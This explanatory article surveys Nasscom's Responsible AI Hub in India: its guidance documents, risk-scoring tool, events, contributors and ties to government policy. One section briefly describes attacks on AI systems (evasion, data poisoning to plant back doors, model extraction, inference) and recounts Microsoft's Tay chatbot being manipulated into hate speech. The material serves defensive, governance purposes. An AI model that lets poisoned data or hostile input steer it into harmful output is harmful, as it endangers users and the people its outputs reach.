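# The Nasscom Responsible AI Hub

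## What is the Nasscom Responsible AI Hub, and how has it changed since 2022?

The Nasscom Responsible AI Hub is both a programme of India's technology trade association and the set of web pages that present the programme. Since October 2022 the hub has published guidance for companies that build or use artificial intelligence, and has brought managers, officials and researchers together at roundtables and conferences. It has no legal powers, so companies can follow all, part or none of the guidance.

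Nasscom, the National Association of Software and Service Companies, was founded in 1988. In a November 2024 press release, Nasscom (2024) said it had over 3,000 member companies, from start-ups to multinationals, and listed policy advocacy among its tasks. It therefore writes guidance on responsible conduct and also represents the companies that any binding rules would affect in dealings with government. Much of what is known about the hub comes only from Nasscom, and this double role is a reason to check its statements against other records where they exist.

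"Responsible AI", which Nasscom shortens to RAI, means building and using AI so that it is fair, safe, private, explainable and accountable. Kaushal (2022), in *Can Economics, Psychology students become AI scientist?*, describes a well-known failure in which an Amazon recruiting tool, trained on data from a period when men dominated the industry, discriminated against female applicants. OpenGov Asia, a news site on government technology, reports that Nasscom's principles include non-discrimination, reliability, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, "positive human values" and compliance.

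Nasscom calls its guidance self-regulation, meaning rules that companies adopt by choice, with no legal penalty for ignoring them. Companies must still follow existing law, such as data protection law. The Indian government has also leaned towards voluntary measures. On 5 November 2025, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) unveiled national AI guidelines (Press Information Bureau, 2025). The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) describe the country's approach as a "techno-legal framework supported by voluntary measures". By then, the hub had taken a voluntary approach for three years.

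The name IndiaAI, which comes up often in the hub's history, refers to two things. The IndiaAI portal is a government-backed website with news, articles and reports about AI. The IndiaAI Mission is MeitY's national AI programme. According to a December 2025 note from the Press Information Bureau, the cabinet approved the mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees over five years.

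### The launch in October 2022

Nasscom opened the hub on 11 October 2022. The date is inferred from Kaushal's report of Wednesday, 12 October, which puts the launch on "Tuesday". At the same event, Nasscom released the hub's first publication, the Responsible AI Resource Kit, which consists of a governance framework, a self-assessment tool for companies and a technical volume called the Architect's Guide.

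Abhishek Singh, a government official who then headed MeitY's National e-Governance Division and the Digital India Corporation, launched the kit. Kaushal reports that Singh wondered at the launch whether a student of economics, psychology or neuroscience might make a better AI scientist than the usual engineering graduate. According to OpenGov Asia, Singh also said the kit would help the government carry out its own programmes. Singh and Debjani Ghosh, then Nasscom's president, agreed that the main difficulty for companies is reconciling their business interests with the principles of responsible AI.

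Gupta, in *Industry body Nasscom launches responsible AI hub and resource kit*, names five industry partners: Fractal Analytics, Microsoft, Deloitte, Tata Consultancy Services and IBM Research. Kaushal names only four, leaving out Microsoft. Gupta's list is almost certainly correct, because Nasscom also counted five partners and seven Microsoft employees are listed as contributors to the Architect's Guide.

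Those contributor pages, at the end of INDIAai's *Responsible AI Architect's Guide*, are the best evidence of who did the work. They list 30 people, seven from Nasscom and 23 from the five partners: seven from Microsoft, six from Deloitte, five from IBM, three from Fractal and two from Tata Consultancy Services. Nobody on the list comes from a government department, a university or a civil society group. Most of the contributors therefore worked for companies that sell AI or advice about it, which may explain why the guide relies on IBM's open-source toolkits and Microsoft's design guidelines.

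The launch event lasted three hours. Nasscom reports on its event page that more than 90 people attended in person and more than 440 online, but it is the only source for these figures. The programme had an opening address, a ministerial keynote, a panel discussion, short talks, a fireside chat and the unveiling of the kit. It covered the state of responsible AI in India, the use of AI in public health and in banking and insurance, and how to explain what an AI system has done. Nasscom had promised speakers from industry, government, academia, think tanks and civil society. Of the 15 people on its speaker list, eight worked for companies, two for law firms and two for Nasscom. One taught at a university and one led a policy institute. Singh was the only serving official. The list includes no minister, although the programme included a ministerial keynote.

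### Aims, staff and money

On the hub's home page Nasscom sets out two aims. One is to spread responsible AI "at scale". The other is to build the industry's capacity and commitment to develop and use AI safely. Nasscom names four groups that it works with:

- AI companies and start-ups
- academic and research institutions
- government departments, both central and state
- international development agencies

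It divides the work into helping companies, supporting government adoption and "guiding policy action". The hub therefore advises companies and also gives the industry a way to influence rules the government may write. Nasscom is open about this in the introduction to *The State of Responsible AI in India 2023* (2023), its survey of company practice, where it hopes the findings will "guide positive regulation" that balances innovation with ethical safeguards.

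The hub belongs to nasscom AI, the association's AI team, and its staff is probably small. The Architect's Guide lists Raj Shekhar, Nasscom's Responsible AI Lead, as the contact person and Ankit Bose as Head of AI. Nasscom's *Deputy Director*, a job notice that was online in April 2024, sought one person with seven to ten years of experience to support both posts. The deputy would write technical guides, organise workshops and training, research regulation in India and abroad, and find partners. The notice gives no headcount, but a large team would normally split those jobs among several people.

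The hub's funding is harder to trace. Its home page lists no budget, funders or staff. The five launch partners clearly gave their employees' time, and Nasscom acknowledged the "support" of the law firm Anand and Anand for a later guide. It is unknown whether any of them gave money.

### Two websites

The hub's publications are split between two websites. Nasscom's site has the hub's home page, its list of roundtables, the surveys and the guidance from 2023 onwards. The 2022 Resource Kit is on the IndiaAI portal.

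The pages on Nasscom's site are brief. The home page has a few paragraphs on the aims and partner groups, and an announcement of the kit. The roundtable page lists events, each with a title, a date, a sentence or two of description and a link to a longer entry. The entry for a panel on governance and risk, Nasscom's *Responsible AI* (2023), is typical in form. It gives the date, the city (Bengaluru), the moderator's name and a short summary of the panellists' suggestions, and names the panellists in an annex.

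Nasscom published the Resource Kit in 2022 on a government-backed portal that it helped to run, so the kit's presence there may not mean that the government had vetted it or adopted it as policy. Digital India Corporation's *National AI Portal* dates the site's launch to 30 May 2020. Vikaspedia's *INDIAai portal*, a page on a public information site, describes the portal as a joint venture of MeitY, the ministry's National e-Governance Division and Nasscom. The Architect's Guide supports this account, because one of the seven Nasscom employees among its contributors was the portal's product and social media lead.

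Control has since moved towards the government, at least on paper. Digital India Corporation's *INDIAai*, which was online in July 2026, describes the portal as a project that began in 2021 and became an independent business division of the corporation in 2023. (It does not explain why this start date differs from the 2020 launch.) Vikaspedia still presented the portal as a joint venture in August 2026. Both accounts can be true if Nasscom co-founded the site and the corporation later took over its management, but it is unclear how much Nasscom still does there.

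### From a toolkit to a conference

The 2022 kit was for companies in any sector. A Nasscom representative said at the launch that it would give the country a "common lingo" to use as a benchmark. OpenAI released ChatGPT seven weeks later, and in 2023 the hub's work turned largely to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

That year's guidelines on generative AI, from Nasscom (2023), are dated June 2023 in their file name. Several of their links lead to the kit on the IndiaAI portal, so Nasscom meant companies to read the two together. Nasscom's roundtable page lists ten events between 12 May and 19 October 2023, eight under the hub's name and two under nasscom AI's. Nearly all dealt with generative AI. The survey of company practice followed in December 2023, with questions that drew on both the kit and the new guidelines. By then, Nasscom had used the "common lingo"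 as a standard for measuring company practice, even if only in its own research.

On 29 November 2024 Nasscom announced *The Developer's Playbook for Responsible AI in India*, a guide to the risks at each stage of AI development and the steps that reduce them. It presented the playbook in New Delhi at the first Confluence for Responsible Intelligence (RICON), the hub's conference. Singh, by then an additional secretary at MeitY and chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission, wrote the foreword, which ties the playbook to the mission's "Safe and Trusted AI" pillar. In its release, Nasscom went further, describing a commitment shared with the Government of India to a "unified industry framework". The foreword is real support from a senior official, but the playbook is voluntary, as the earlier kit was.

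Nasscom held RICON again in January 2026. Rajesh Nambiar, who succeeded Ghosh as president, said that responsibility can no longer wait because AI systems are already in use in real markets and democracies (Padmanabhan, 2026, *AI is now a foundation of governance and growth*). Nasscom also published a new survey at the conference (Lokmat Times, 2026, *Nearly 60% of Indian businesses confident in scaling AI responsibly*).

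Since then Nasscom and its affiliates have remained active in responsible AI, though it is unclear how much of the work involves the hub. In June 2026 Nasscom and the UN human rights office held a closed-door consultation in New Delhi on putting AI principles into practice, according to Prokerala's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026). AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are a pressing new subject for companies that deploy AI. In October the Data Security Council of India, a Nasscom affiliate separate from the hub, published a guide to legal liability for these agents. Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026) describes the guide as a live discussion paper, open to comments from industry.

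### The promise to keep the kit up to date

Gupta reports that Nasscom promised at the launch to maintain the Resource Kit as an "evolving reference" and to keep adding the latest research and best practice from industry, government, academia and civil society. In an interview on the IndiaAI portal, *Fractal's contributors on developing the NASSCOM Responsible AI Resource Kit*, contributors from Fractal also said the kit would need "constant enhancements", because they expected results in practice to differ from what its authors had planned for.

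The web pages show little sign of that upkeep. On 17 November 2025 the hub's home page still included the statement that Nasscom had "recently launched" the kit, which was then more than three years old. The wording was the same in December 2024. On 12 January 2026 the newest entry on the roundtable page was from 19 October 2023, and the list was the same as in March 2025. Nasscom may have changed either page since those dates.

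The stale pages are weak evidence about the programme, since Nasscom was preparing a conference and a national survey during the months when the home page did not change. The Architect's Guide is better evidence, because the promise was about the kit itself. In September 2025, the version on the IndiaAI portal had no chapter on generative AI in its table of contents. Its three case studies covered a system for monitoring social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic, a hiring tool at an American company, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot released in 2016 that Twitter users taught to produce hate speech. The guide still listed the Responsible AI Lead from the launch period as its "contact person".

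Nasscom published new documents alongside the old one. The generative AI guidelines and the playbook cover topics that the kit does not, so in a looser sense the hub's guidance has evolved. In practice, a company starting from the home page as of November 2025 would see the 2022 kit first, described as "recently launched", and would have to know about the later guides to look for them.

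## What guidance does the hub publish, and how would a company use it?

A company could use the Resource Kit to rank its risks and plan technical tests, and the Developer's Playbook to look for gaps at each stage of a project. The 2023 guidelines on generative AI are mostly principles.

### The Resource Kit

The kit has three parts. The governance framework helps managers decide which AI projects are too risky. A company uses the maturity assessment tool to rate its own practices. The Architect's Guide is for the engineers who build the system.

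The most usable piece of the governance framework is Nasscom's *Risk Identification and Assessment Tool*. It lists 43 risks in 11 categories, from biased training data to the loss of staff expertise. A company picks the risks that apply to its project, gives each a score from 1 to 5 for impact and another for likelihood, and multiplies the two:

risk score = impact × likelihood

A score of 15 or more is high, 10 to 14 is medium, and below 10 is low. The company then plots the risks on a red, yellow and green chart. It can also rate how quickly each risk would take effect and how exposed the company is, but these ratings appear on the chart as bubbles and do not change the score. Nasscom advises companies to discard a high-risk system or monitor it closely.

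The scoring can understate severe risks. The lowest likelihood rating covers any chance up to 20%, so a risk with the worst possible impact and a one-in-five chance of happening scores only 5, which puts it in the lowest-priority group.

Another weakness of the impact score is that it mostly measures harm to the company. The score is the highest of seven ratings: three for revenue and margins, and one each for growth, regulatory trouble, brand and information security. Only the security of customers' data concerns harm to anyone else. The list of 43 risks includes AI that unfairly shuts people out of services, but a company would score that risk by the harm to itself. Nasscom leaves firms to define their own impact scales, so a careful firm could add a rating for harm to the public.

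### The Architect's Guide, stage by stage

INDIAai's Architect's Guide opens with a chapter on designing for users. One example is a driver who does not know that a semi-autonomous car detects only moving objects, and hits a parked fire engine. The guide then follows an AI project through seven stages:

1. Impact assessment. Before building anything, the team works out whom the system could harm. It might deny people jobs or loans, work badly for some users (a voice assistant that mishears one accent) or repeat insulting stereotypes. The findings may lead a company to delay the system or drop a feature.
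2. Data collection and processing. The team looks for bias, collects no more data than the model needs, and records the dataset's origin, contents and later changes in a document with 13 sections.
3. Prototyping. Data scientists, lawyers and social scientists agree on measures of fairness, privacy and robustness, and track them on a dashboard. They also look for proxies, such as a postal code that reveals which community a person belongs to.
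4. Testing. The team tests whether the model does its job, treats groups fairly and withstands attack. One fairness test changes details of an input to see whether the prediction changes.
5. Building for production. Data scientists often build a model on a copy of the company's data and hand a finished file to the software developers. The guide's remedy is a shared, automated process that runs fairness and explanation tools on every new version.
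6. Deployment. A ten-point checklist runs from the expected number of users to a channel for feedback and complaints.
7. Monitoring. The team watches for drift, which happens when live data move away from the data used in training. It repeats its checks after a major update, a shift in the data or a change in the rules.

The data chapter describes seven types of bias.

| Bias | How it arises | Example |
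|---|---|---|
| Sample | The data leave out people the model will serve | A gender classifier trained on one ethnicity and one gender |
| Exclusion | The team removes a feature that mattered | Spending data without the city, which hides the gap between town and country |
| Measurement | Training data differ from live data, or the measurements are faulty | Training photos and live photos from different cameras |
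| Observer | Researchers see what they expect to see | Labels that follow the labeller's opinions |
| Recall | Labellers treat similar items differently | One phone marked "damaged", a similar one "partially damaged" |
| Racial | The data favour one demographic group | Speech recognition that works less well for people of colour |
| Association | The data repeat a cultural stereotype | Records in which every doctor is a man and every nurse a woman |

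These types overlap. Recall bias is a kind of measurement bias, and a set of photos with few dark-skinned faces has both sample and racial bias. None of the seven entries mentions caste, an obvious basis of discrimination in India, so an Indian company would have to add it.

A team can correct bias in the training data, the learning algorithm or the model's predictions, depending on which of these it can change. A company that buys a closed model can usually adjust only the predictions.

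### Four kinds of attack

The guide's chapter on tools covers four ways to attack an AI system:

- Evasion: the attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, for example by sticking patches on a traffic sign to mislead a self-driving car.
- Poisoning: the attacker tampers with the training data, either to make the model worse or to plant a back door.
- Extraction: the attacker queries the model again and again to copy it or recover its training data.
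- Inference: the attacker uses repeated queries to learn sensitive information, such as personal details in the training data.

These definitions make extraction and inference hard to tell apart. The deployment chapter's list replaces inference with attacks that overload the system until it stops working, so a company should plan for all five types of attack.

The suggested defences include training the model on manipulated examples with the correct labels, filtering suspicious inputs, and hiring or appointing a "red team" to attack the system before outsiders do. The guide recommends IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library, for much of this work. It has no advice on hostile prompts to chatbots, which became a common problem only after its publication. The playbook addresses these prompts by linking to PromptBench and Meta's CyberSecEval, which test language models.

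### Three case studies without measurements

Fractal, IBM and Microsoft each supplied one of the guide's three case studies, and each describes its own work.

Fractal worked with a drone manufacturer during the COVID-19 pandemic to spot people who broke social distancing rules. Its software flagged breaches in live video and counted them by location for a public authority. Fractal blurred the people in the video, encrypted their identities and logged every attempt to look one up. Under "transparency", it describes how authorised officials could recover a person's identity, but it does not mention telling the people on camera anything. Fractal itself judged the project acceptable, and it does not report how accurate the system was or how often officials identified someone.

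IBM's customer, a large American employer it does not name, wanted to find bias in its hiring models and explain their decisions to managers. IBM supplied its Watson monitoring tool. IBM says the customer now checks for bias and reduces it, and that automation has freed data scientists for other work. It gives no figures for bias before or after the customer adopted the tool.

Microsoft's case study covers its chatbot Tay, which Twitter users corrupted within 24 hours. The company responded with content filters and "supervisors" for systems that learn automatically. The case study includes no test results showing how well these worked.

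The cases are useful as a source of questions. Fractal's lists questions for each project stage, such as who benefits and who should have access to what information. But the cases are weak evidence that the guide's methods reduce harm, because none of the three companies measured harm or had an outsider check its account.

### The 2023 guidelines on generative AI

The June 2023 guidelines set out duties for researchers, developers and users of generative AI. According to *Nasscom unveils guidelines for generative AI*, a summary by the law firm Fox Mandal, developers should assess risks throughout a system's life, follow data protection and intellectual property rules, and publish their data and algorithm sources along with other non-proprietary details. Users should follow the terms of service. IT Voice reports an exception for developers who can show that publishing their sources would endanger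 public safety. The guidelines cover harms including misinformation, bias, job losses, environmental damage and cyberattacks. Frontline notes that they are not an operational manual, and quotes the technologist Anivar Aravind, who welcomed them but wanted more attention to how companies roll AI out in India, where datasets are limited. MediaNama's *NASSCOM issues guidelines on research, development and use of Generative AI* (2023) asked whether and how anyone would implement them. The playbook, published 17 months later, partly answers that question.

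### The Developer's Playbook

*The Developer's Playbook for Responsible AI in India* (Shekhar and Mithal, 2024) breaks the work into steps that a project team can tick off. It contains three guides, one each for discriminative models (which classify data or predict an outcome), generative models, and software applications built on either kind of model. Each guide has the same four stages, and each stage has a lettered list of risks with steps to reduce them.

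| Stage | Discriminative model | Generative model | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conception | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Collection, processing and use of data | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Design, development and testing | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Deployment, monitoring and maintenance | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total risks | 14 | 12 | 14 |

The entry on "uncontrolled deployment" is typical. It recommends that a team release the system to a small group first, watch for drift, collect incident reports, handle complaints and know how to return to an earlier version. Many entries also link to outside tools and templates, and several link back to the Architect's Guide.

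The three guides share much of their text. The generative guide adds a step on labelling outputs as AI-generated. The application guide adds steps on choosing a suitable model, confirming that its developer has protected it against attack, and making sure users know they are dealing with a machine.

The generative guide lists two fewer risks because it omits outputs that nobody can explain and models that nobody can interpret. Shekhar and Mithal give no reason. Both risks are in the application guide, so a company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model would still have to consider them, which may be difficult because it often cannot see inside the model.

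### How the playbook applies India's data protection law

All three guides cover the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023, India's general law on personal data, under the first risk of the data stage. Before using someone's data to build a model, a team should go through three questions, with expert advice:

1. Is the data "publicly available"? This means that the person made it public, or that someone else had a legal duty to do so. If the answer is yes, the Act does not apply, but the team should record the source.
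2. If not, is this a "legitimate use", which the Act allows without consent? If so, the team should document the data for internal or external reviewers.
3. If neither applies, does the team have the person's consent for this purpose?

The first question matters a great deal for data copied from the web. If a stranger posted someone's details online without a legal duty to do so, the data do not meet the playbook's definition, even though they are easy to find.

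A request for consent must explain what data the company collects, how and why, and how it will use the data. It must also explain how to withdraw consent, raise a grievance and complain to the data protection board. A company that later wants to use the data for another model needs fresh consent. A company should erase the data once they have served their purpose or the person withdraws consent, unless a law requires it to keep them.

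The advice on erasure is the least satisfying. Deleting a record from a database is simple, but removing its influence from a trained model can be very hard. Where erasure is technically infeasible, Shekhar and Mithal tell developers to "register your constraints" for risk assessors or auditors. A written record may help an auditor, but it does not remove the legal duty. The playbook dates from November 2024, so a company should check its steps against the Act and any later rules.

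### A worked example: a bank's loan model

The Architect's Guide shows that different people need different explanations of the same model, using the example of a bank that builds a model to recommend whether to approve a loan.

The data scientist needs to know how the model behaves overall, especially whether it relies on coincidences in the data. One way to check this is to train a simple, transparent model to imitate the complicated one. The loan officer needs the reasons for a single decision, in a form they can pass on to the applicant. The applicant wants to know the result and what would change it. In the guide's example, the model rejects Taylor's application but would have approved it if Taylor's income had been $10,000 higher.

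Taylor's explanation is useful, but it does not show that the decision was fair. To check fairness, the guide suggests rerunning the bank's existing accuracy tests using only applicants from a minority. A much worse result may mean that the training data were biased or lacked variety. This test is easy to run and worth doing, but if the bank counts its past decisions as the correct answers, a model that repeats old discrimination will look accurate for everyone.

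The playbook has no loan example of its own. Its guide for discriminative models would apply to the bank roughly as follows.

| Stage | Risks in the playbook | What the bank would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Conception | A: model unfit for its purpose. B: unclear accountability | Which loans and regions the model covers, whether it is worse to refuse a good borrower or approve a bad one, and who can overrule the model |
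| Data | A: breach of privacy law. B: biased, dangerous or illegal outputs. C: unauthorised use of non-personal or proprietary data. D: data breach | Whether it may reuse customers' records, whether past borrowers resemble future applicants, and whether its licences cover bought-in data |
| Design and testing | A: misuse of a third party's model. B: misuse of bought-in or AI-written code. C: poor security and robustness. D: lack of transparency. E: unexplainable outputs. F: uninterpretable model | How the model performs under stress, what reasons the officer and applicant will receive, and what auditors can inspect |
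| Deployment | A: uncontrolled deployment. B: misuse by third parties | Which branches use the model first, how applicants can complain, and when to withdraw it |

Risks E and F are similar, but explaining an output is for the end user, while making the model interpretable is for risk assessors and auditors. Both apply only where the context demands it, and Shekhar and Mithal consider the need greatest when fundamental rights, life or safety are at stake. Even if a bank argues that a personal loan puts none of these at stake, the test for explaining outputs also includes what users expect, and most people who are refused a loan expect a reason.

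If the bank puts the model into software for its loan officers, the application guide also applies. The playbook tells developers to follow their sector regulator's standards, but its reference list includes two circulars from the securities regulator and nothing from the Reserve Bank of India, which supervises banks.

### Limits and later versions

Shekhar and Mithal write that the playbook is voluntary, that it is not exhaustive for any type of AI, and that developers should not treat its steps as rigid rules. Some steps will not suit every developer. For example, a developer who releases an open-source model may be unable to monitor how others use it.

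The playbook also does not assign responsibility between companies. If the bank buys its model from a supplier and the model discriminates, the playbook does not say which of them should have caught the problem. It tells both to define their roles in contracts, which may favour whichever side has more bargaining power.

The steps also leave a lot to judgement. For instance, data should be of "acceptable quality", but the steps give no threshold. The playbook does not rank its risks either. A company short of time could score them with the 2022 risk tool, provided it corrects for that tool's neglect of rare disasters and harm to the public.

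According to the preface, there will be future versions of the playbook. In December 2024, three weeks after its release, the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that Nasscom and industry were working on voluntary guidelines for safe AI. It is unclear whether these guidelines were the playbook or something new. The 2024 edition has no separate guide for AI agents, so a company building an agent would have to start with the application guide. The Data Security Council of India's October 2026 guide covers legal liability for agents, which is a narrower subject than how to build them safely.

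## How does the hub connect industry, academia and government, and whom does it train?

The hub mainly connects companies with one another and with a few government officials. Academics and civil society researchers have played a smaller part, mostly since 2024. Nasscom lists capacity building among the hub's activities but doesn't name any courses on the hub's home page.

### The events of 2023

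The hub ran eight of the ten roundtables and panels that Nasscom lists for May to October 2023. The wider nasscom AI team ran the other two, on investment and intellectual property.

| Date | Subject | City | Organiser | Partner or host event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Generative AI's impact on business | Not given | Hub | Nasscom Member Connect |
| 2 June | Human values in generative AI | Bengaluru | Hub | Nasscom GCC Conclave |
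| 7 June | Using generative AI responsibly | Bengaluru | Hub | Target in India |
| 20 June | Investment and intellectual property in start-ups | Bengaluru | nasscom AI | Telangana AI Mission, Nasscom 10000 Startups |
| 23 June | Generative AI in outsourced business services | Not given | Hub | Nasscom Member Connect |
| 7 July | Data protection | Hyderabad | Hub | Telangana AI Mission, Capgemini |
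| 7 July | Investment and intellectual property in start-ups | Hyderabad | nasscom AI | Telangana AI Mission |
| 22 August | Future and ethics of generative AI | New Delhi | Hub | Nasscom Annual Technology Summit |
| 19 October | Governance, risk and compliance | Bengaluru | Hub | Nasscom Generative AI Confluence |
| 19 October | How senior executives can measure compliance | Bengaluru | Hub | Nasscom Generative AI Confluence |

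The Telangana AI Mission, a state programme, is the only government partner on the list, which includes no universities. Target in India is the local arm of an American retailer, and Capgemini is a consultancy.

Most of these events were meetings of senior people from industry. Nasscom describes the participants at several of them as "industry leaders" or "AI leaders", and calls only the data protection roundtable "multi-stakeholder". The August roundtable also included public policy experts. Four of the hub's eight events took place inside larger Nasscom conferences, so they probably drew on Nasscom's existing audience.

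The published results are limited. According to Nasscom, panellists at the governance discussion on 19 October wanted better ways to evaluate AI, more diversity of language and culture, and clearer guidance on what happens to a model after its developer hands it over. The Developer's Playbook, published a year later, tells developers to consider the language and culture of the places where they will deploy a model, but that advice is common and could have come from elsewhere.

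### RICON and the UN consultation

Nasscom scheduled the first RICON for 21 November 2024 at the Taj Mahal Hotel in New Delhi. In the announcement, Nasscom (2024) says the event was the hub's idea and describes it as a forum for "high-level decision-makers and stakeholders" to discuss AI risks, current safety practices and ways to work together. People had to register their interest and wait for Nasscom to accept them.

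The schedule from Nasscom (2024) runs from a welcome at 9:30 am to closing remarks just before 2 pm. It allots ten minutes to the launch of the playbook, then 40 minutes to "The Playbook in Practice", in which Amritendu Mukherjee of NeuroPixel.ai and Ayushi Agarwal of United We Care were to show how their start-ups use it. The schedule doesn't record what the speakers actually said.

Both speakers had reviewed the playbook before publication, as had two of Agarwal's colleagues. The speakers' talks could show that its steps are workable in a small company, but they are weaker evidence that a developer who had no part in writing the playbook would find it as easy to use.

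Two later sessions covered open disputes, one of which was how seriously to take AI risk. Some people warn that AI could lead to catastrophe, while others think these warnings are overblown and worry that they distract regulators from bias and misinformation. The speakers came from IBM, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, the health organisation PATH and the Esya Centre, a think tank.

The other session was about whether investors should make responsible AI a condition of funding a start-up. Such a condition would give start-ups a financial reason to follow voluntary guidance. The panel had two investors, a lawyer and the head of Infosys's responsible AI office in India, but no start-up founders, who would have to meet the condition.

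The schedule lists 22 speakers and moderators. Nine were from companies, law firms or investment funds, including the two start-up speakers, and three were from Nasscom. Six worked for think tanks, foundations or other non-profits. Singh was the only Indian government official, and one moderator was from UNESCO. The schedule lists no employer for another moderator, a researcher and adviser on AI ethics. The only speaker with a university post was the fellow from Harvard, so the conference did little to include Indian academics, at least as speakers or moderators.

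Nasscom held the second RICON in New Delhi on 22 January 2026. The India AI Impact Summit, a much larger government event, opened in the same city less than four weeks later.

Nasscom as a whole, rather than the hub, seems to have organized the June 2026 consultation with the UN human rights office. A report by the news agency IANS, carried by Ten News, names Nasscom as joint convenor and does not mention the hub, though the hub's staff may have helped. Nasscom's partner was the office's B-Tech Project, which applies UN principles on business and human rights to technology companies.

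The meeting followed an event on safe and trusted AI at the February summit. Participants came from companies, government, embassies, international institutions, universities and civil society. They discussed how companies can use audits, impact assessments and accessible complaint procedures to find and address harm to people's rights. The group was wider than at most of the 2023 events. But the meeting was closed and the report names no participants, so it is impossible to tell how much influence the academics or civil society groups had.

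### Who wrote the guidance

The credits in the hub's two main documents better indicate who takes part. INDIAai's Architect's Guide lists contributors without separating authors from advisers, while Shekhar and Mithal separate the people who directed or drafted the playbook from those who gave "insights and feedback".

| Affiliation | Architect's Guide (2022): contributors | Playbook (2024): direction and drafting | Playbook (2024): feedback |
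|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 23 | 0 | 45 |
| Nasscom | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Law firms and legal consultants | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Civil society and think tanks | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Academics | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| United Nations | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Professional association | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Government working group | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 8 | 59 |

The playbook drew on a wider range of people. The three academics came from the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur and the Indian School of Business. The civil society group included researchers from the Centre for Internet and Society and the Takshashila Institution. The UN contributor leads a project on AI in products at the Economic Commission for Europe. The RICON schedule lists the person from the government working group only as a researcher and adviser, so the contributors may not include any serving officials.

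Companies supplied 77% of the guide's contributors and 76% of the playbook's reviewers, but the number of companies rose from five to 35. Four of the original partners took part again, while Deloitte did not. They were joined by many start-ups and by companies that use AI in other businesses, such as Flipkart, American Express and the hospital group Fortis. This wider range of companies makes it harder for one or two large suppliers to steer the text.

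Nasscom and the law firm Anand and Anand did all the drafting, and the credits do not show which comments they accepted. The credits list no consumer group or trade union.

The playbook also links developers to academic work, including a paper by the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy on involving affected people in AI development. Ameen Jauhar, who co-wrote the paper, was due to give a ten-minute talk on the subject at RICON.

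### The link with government

Abhishek Singh is the clearest link between the hub and the government. He launched the Resource Kit and wrote the playbook's foreword, which presents the playbook as an attempt to harmonise how the public and private sectors manage risk, in line with the IndiaAI Mission's Safe and Trusted AI pillar.

MeitY's *AI Governance and Development* (2024), a parliamentary answer from December, lists eight responsible AI projects that the ministry selected under the same pillar. Although the hub is in line with the mission, Nasscom is not a participant in any of these projects. Seven of the eight involve a university or research institute, on subjects such as removing data from trained models and testing models for fairness. The government can therefore reach academics without the hub.

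MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025 cite Nasscom's playbook in an annex on voluntary measures. It is the annex's only example of "responsible AI principles", a category for non-binding guidelines that organisations adopt for themselves, though the playbook is more practical than that label suggests. The reference list also includes Nasscom's AI Adoption Index, as a source on how quickly different sectors are taking up AI.

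Neither citation requires companies to follow the playbook. The guidelines' seven central principles come from a Reserve Bank of India committee, not Nasscom. Still, the citation in the annex is the best evidence that the hub's work has reached national policy, because it appears in a government document.

Singh, who took part in the hub's launch as a government official, and Debjani Ghosh, who did so as Nasscom's president, both sat on the committee that drafted the guidelines. Ghosh was by then a fellow at NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and had also served on the sub-committee that prepared an earlier draft. No one on the committee is listed as a Nasscom employee.

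Nasscom praised the AI governance guidelines for putting coordination ahead of control and avoiding an "over-centralised regulator", according to The Week's *AI Governance Guidelines balanced innovation-centred Nasscom* (2025). Lokmat Times reports that Nasscom called the statement that India needs no separate AI law for now "a near-verbatim reflection of our position".

That match does not prove that Nasscom caused the decision. MeitY received more than 2,500 submissions on the earlier draft, from universities, think tanks, companies and individuals as well as industry associations. *India's AI Regulation Journey* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment interview about research on the views of different groups, reports that there was already broad agreement in India that a new AI law was unnecessary. Nasscom was probably one of several influences, though it had unusually good access.

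### Training

It is unclear whether the hub formally trains anyone. Nasscom refers to "stakeholder sensitization and capacity building" on the home page but names no course, syllabus or certificate. Neither that page nor the list of roundtables gives the number of people trained. The hub may run sessions not listed there, since its 2024 job notice for a deputy director included organising workshops and training.

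The hub demonstrably offers written guidance for engineers and managers, and events where senior people exchange views. A junior developer or a small company outside the big cities would mostly have to rely on the written guidance.

Nasscom and MeitY run a large online training programme called FutureSkills Prime. It offers courses in ten technologies, including AI, cyber security and robotic process automation. In its December 2024 answer, MeitY reported that 865,000 people had "enrolled/trained", 320,000 of them in AI or big data, which had 172 courses. Public training centres in the programme had also taught AI to 2,879 government officials and trainers.

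These figures should not be credited to the hub. They combine people who signed up with people who finished, and AI with big data. A course on building a model may not cover fairness or privacy, and MeitY does not say how many of the 172 courses cover responsible AI.

### Should an industry write its own rules?

A trade association has a reason to keep its guidance mild, because strict guidance would cost its members money. It can also cite voluntary guidance as a reason for the government not to regulate.

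On 4 November 2022, within a month of the hub's launch, Nasscom and the Data Security Council of India responded to a consultation by the telecom regulator. *NASSCOM & DSCI feedback to the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI)* (2022) recommended "resisting over-regulation in anticipation" and cited Nasscom's new guide as an example of what industry could do without legislation.

They wanted India to first pass a binding law on personal data, which it did not yet have. The government should then, in their view, identify high-risk uses of AI, check whether existing laws covered them, and write narrow rules for any gaps. They argued that rules should address specific products rather than AI in general, because a self-driving car and a surgical robot raise such different problems. They also argued that a broad definition of AI might cover ordinary software, and thought the field was too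 young for the government to impose one version of responsible practice on everyone.

Amlan Mohanty, a lead author of MeitY's guidelines, has defended the voluntary approach, telling the German broadcaster DW that it gives developers "more freedom to innovate" than the European Union's AI Act, which sets strict duties based on risk. The drafting committee adds that voluntary measures are quick to change and can produce evidence for later laws. It expects that some may become mandatory as the industry matures.

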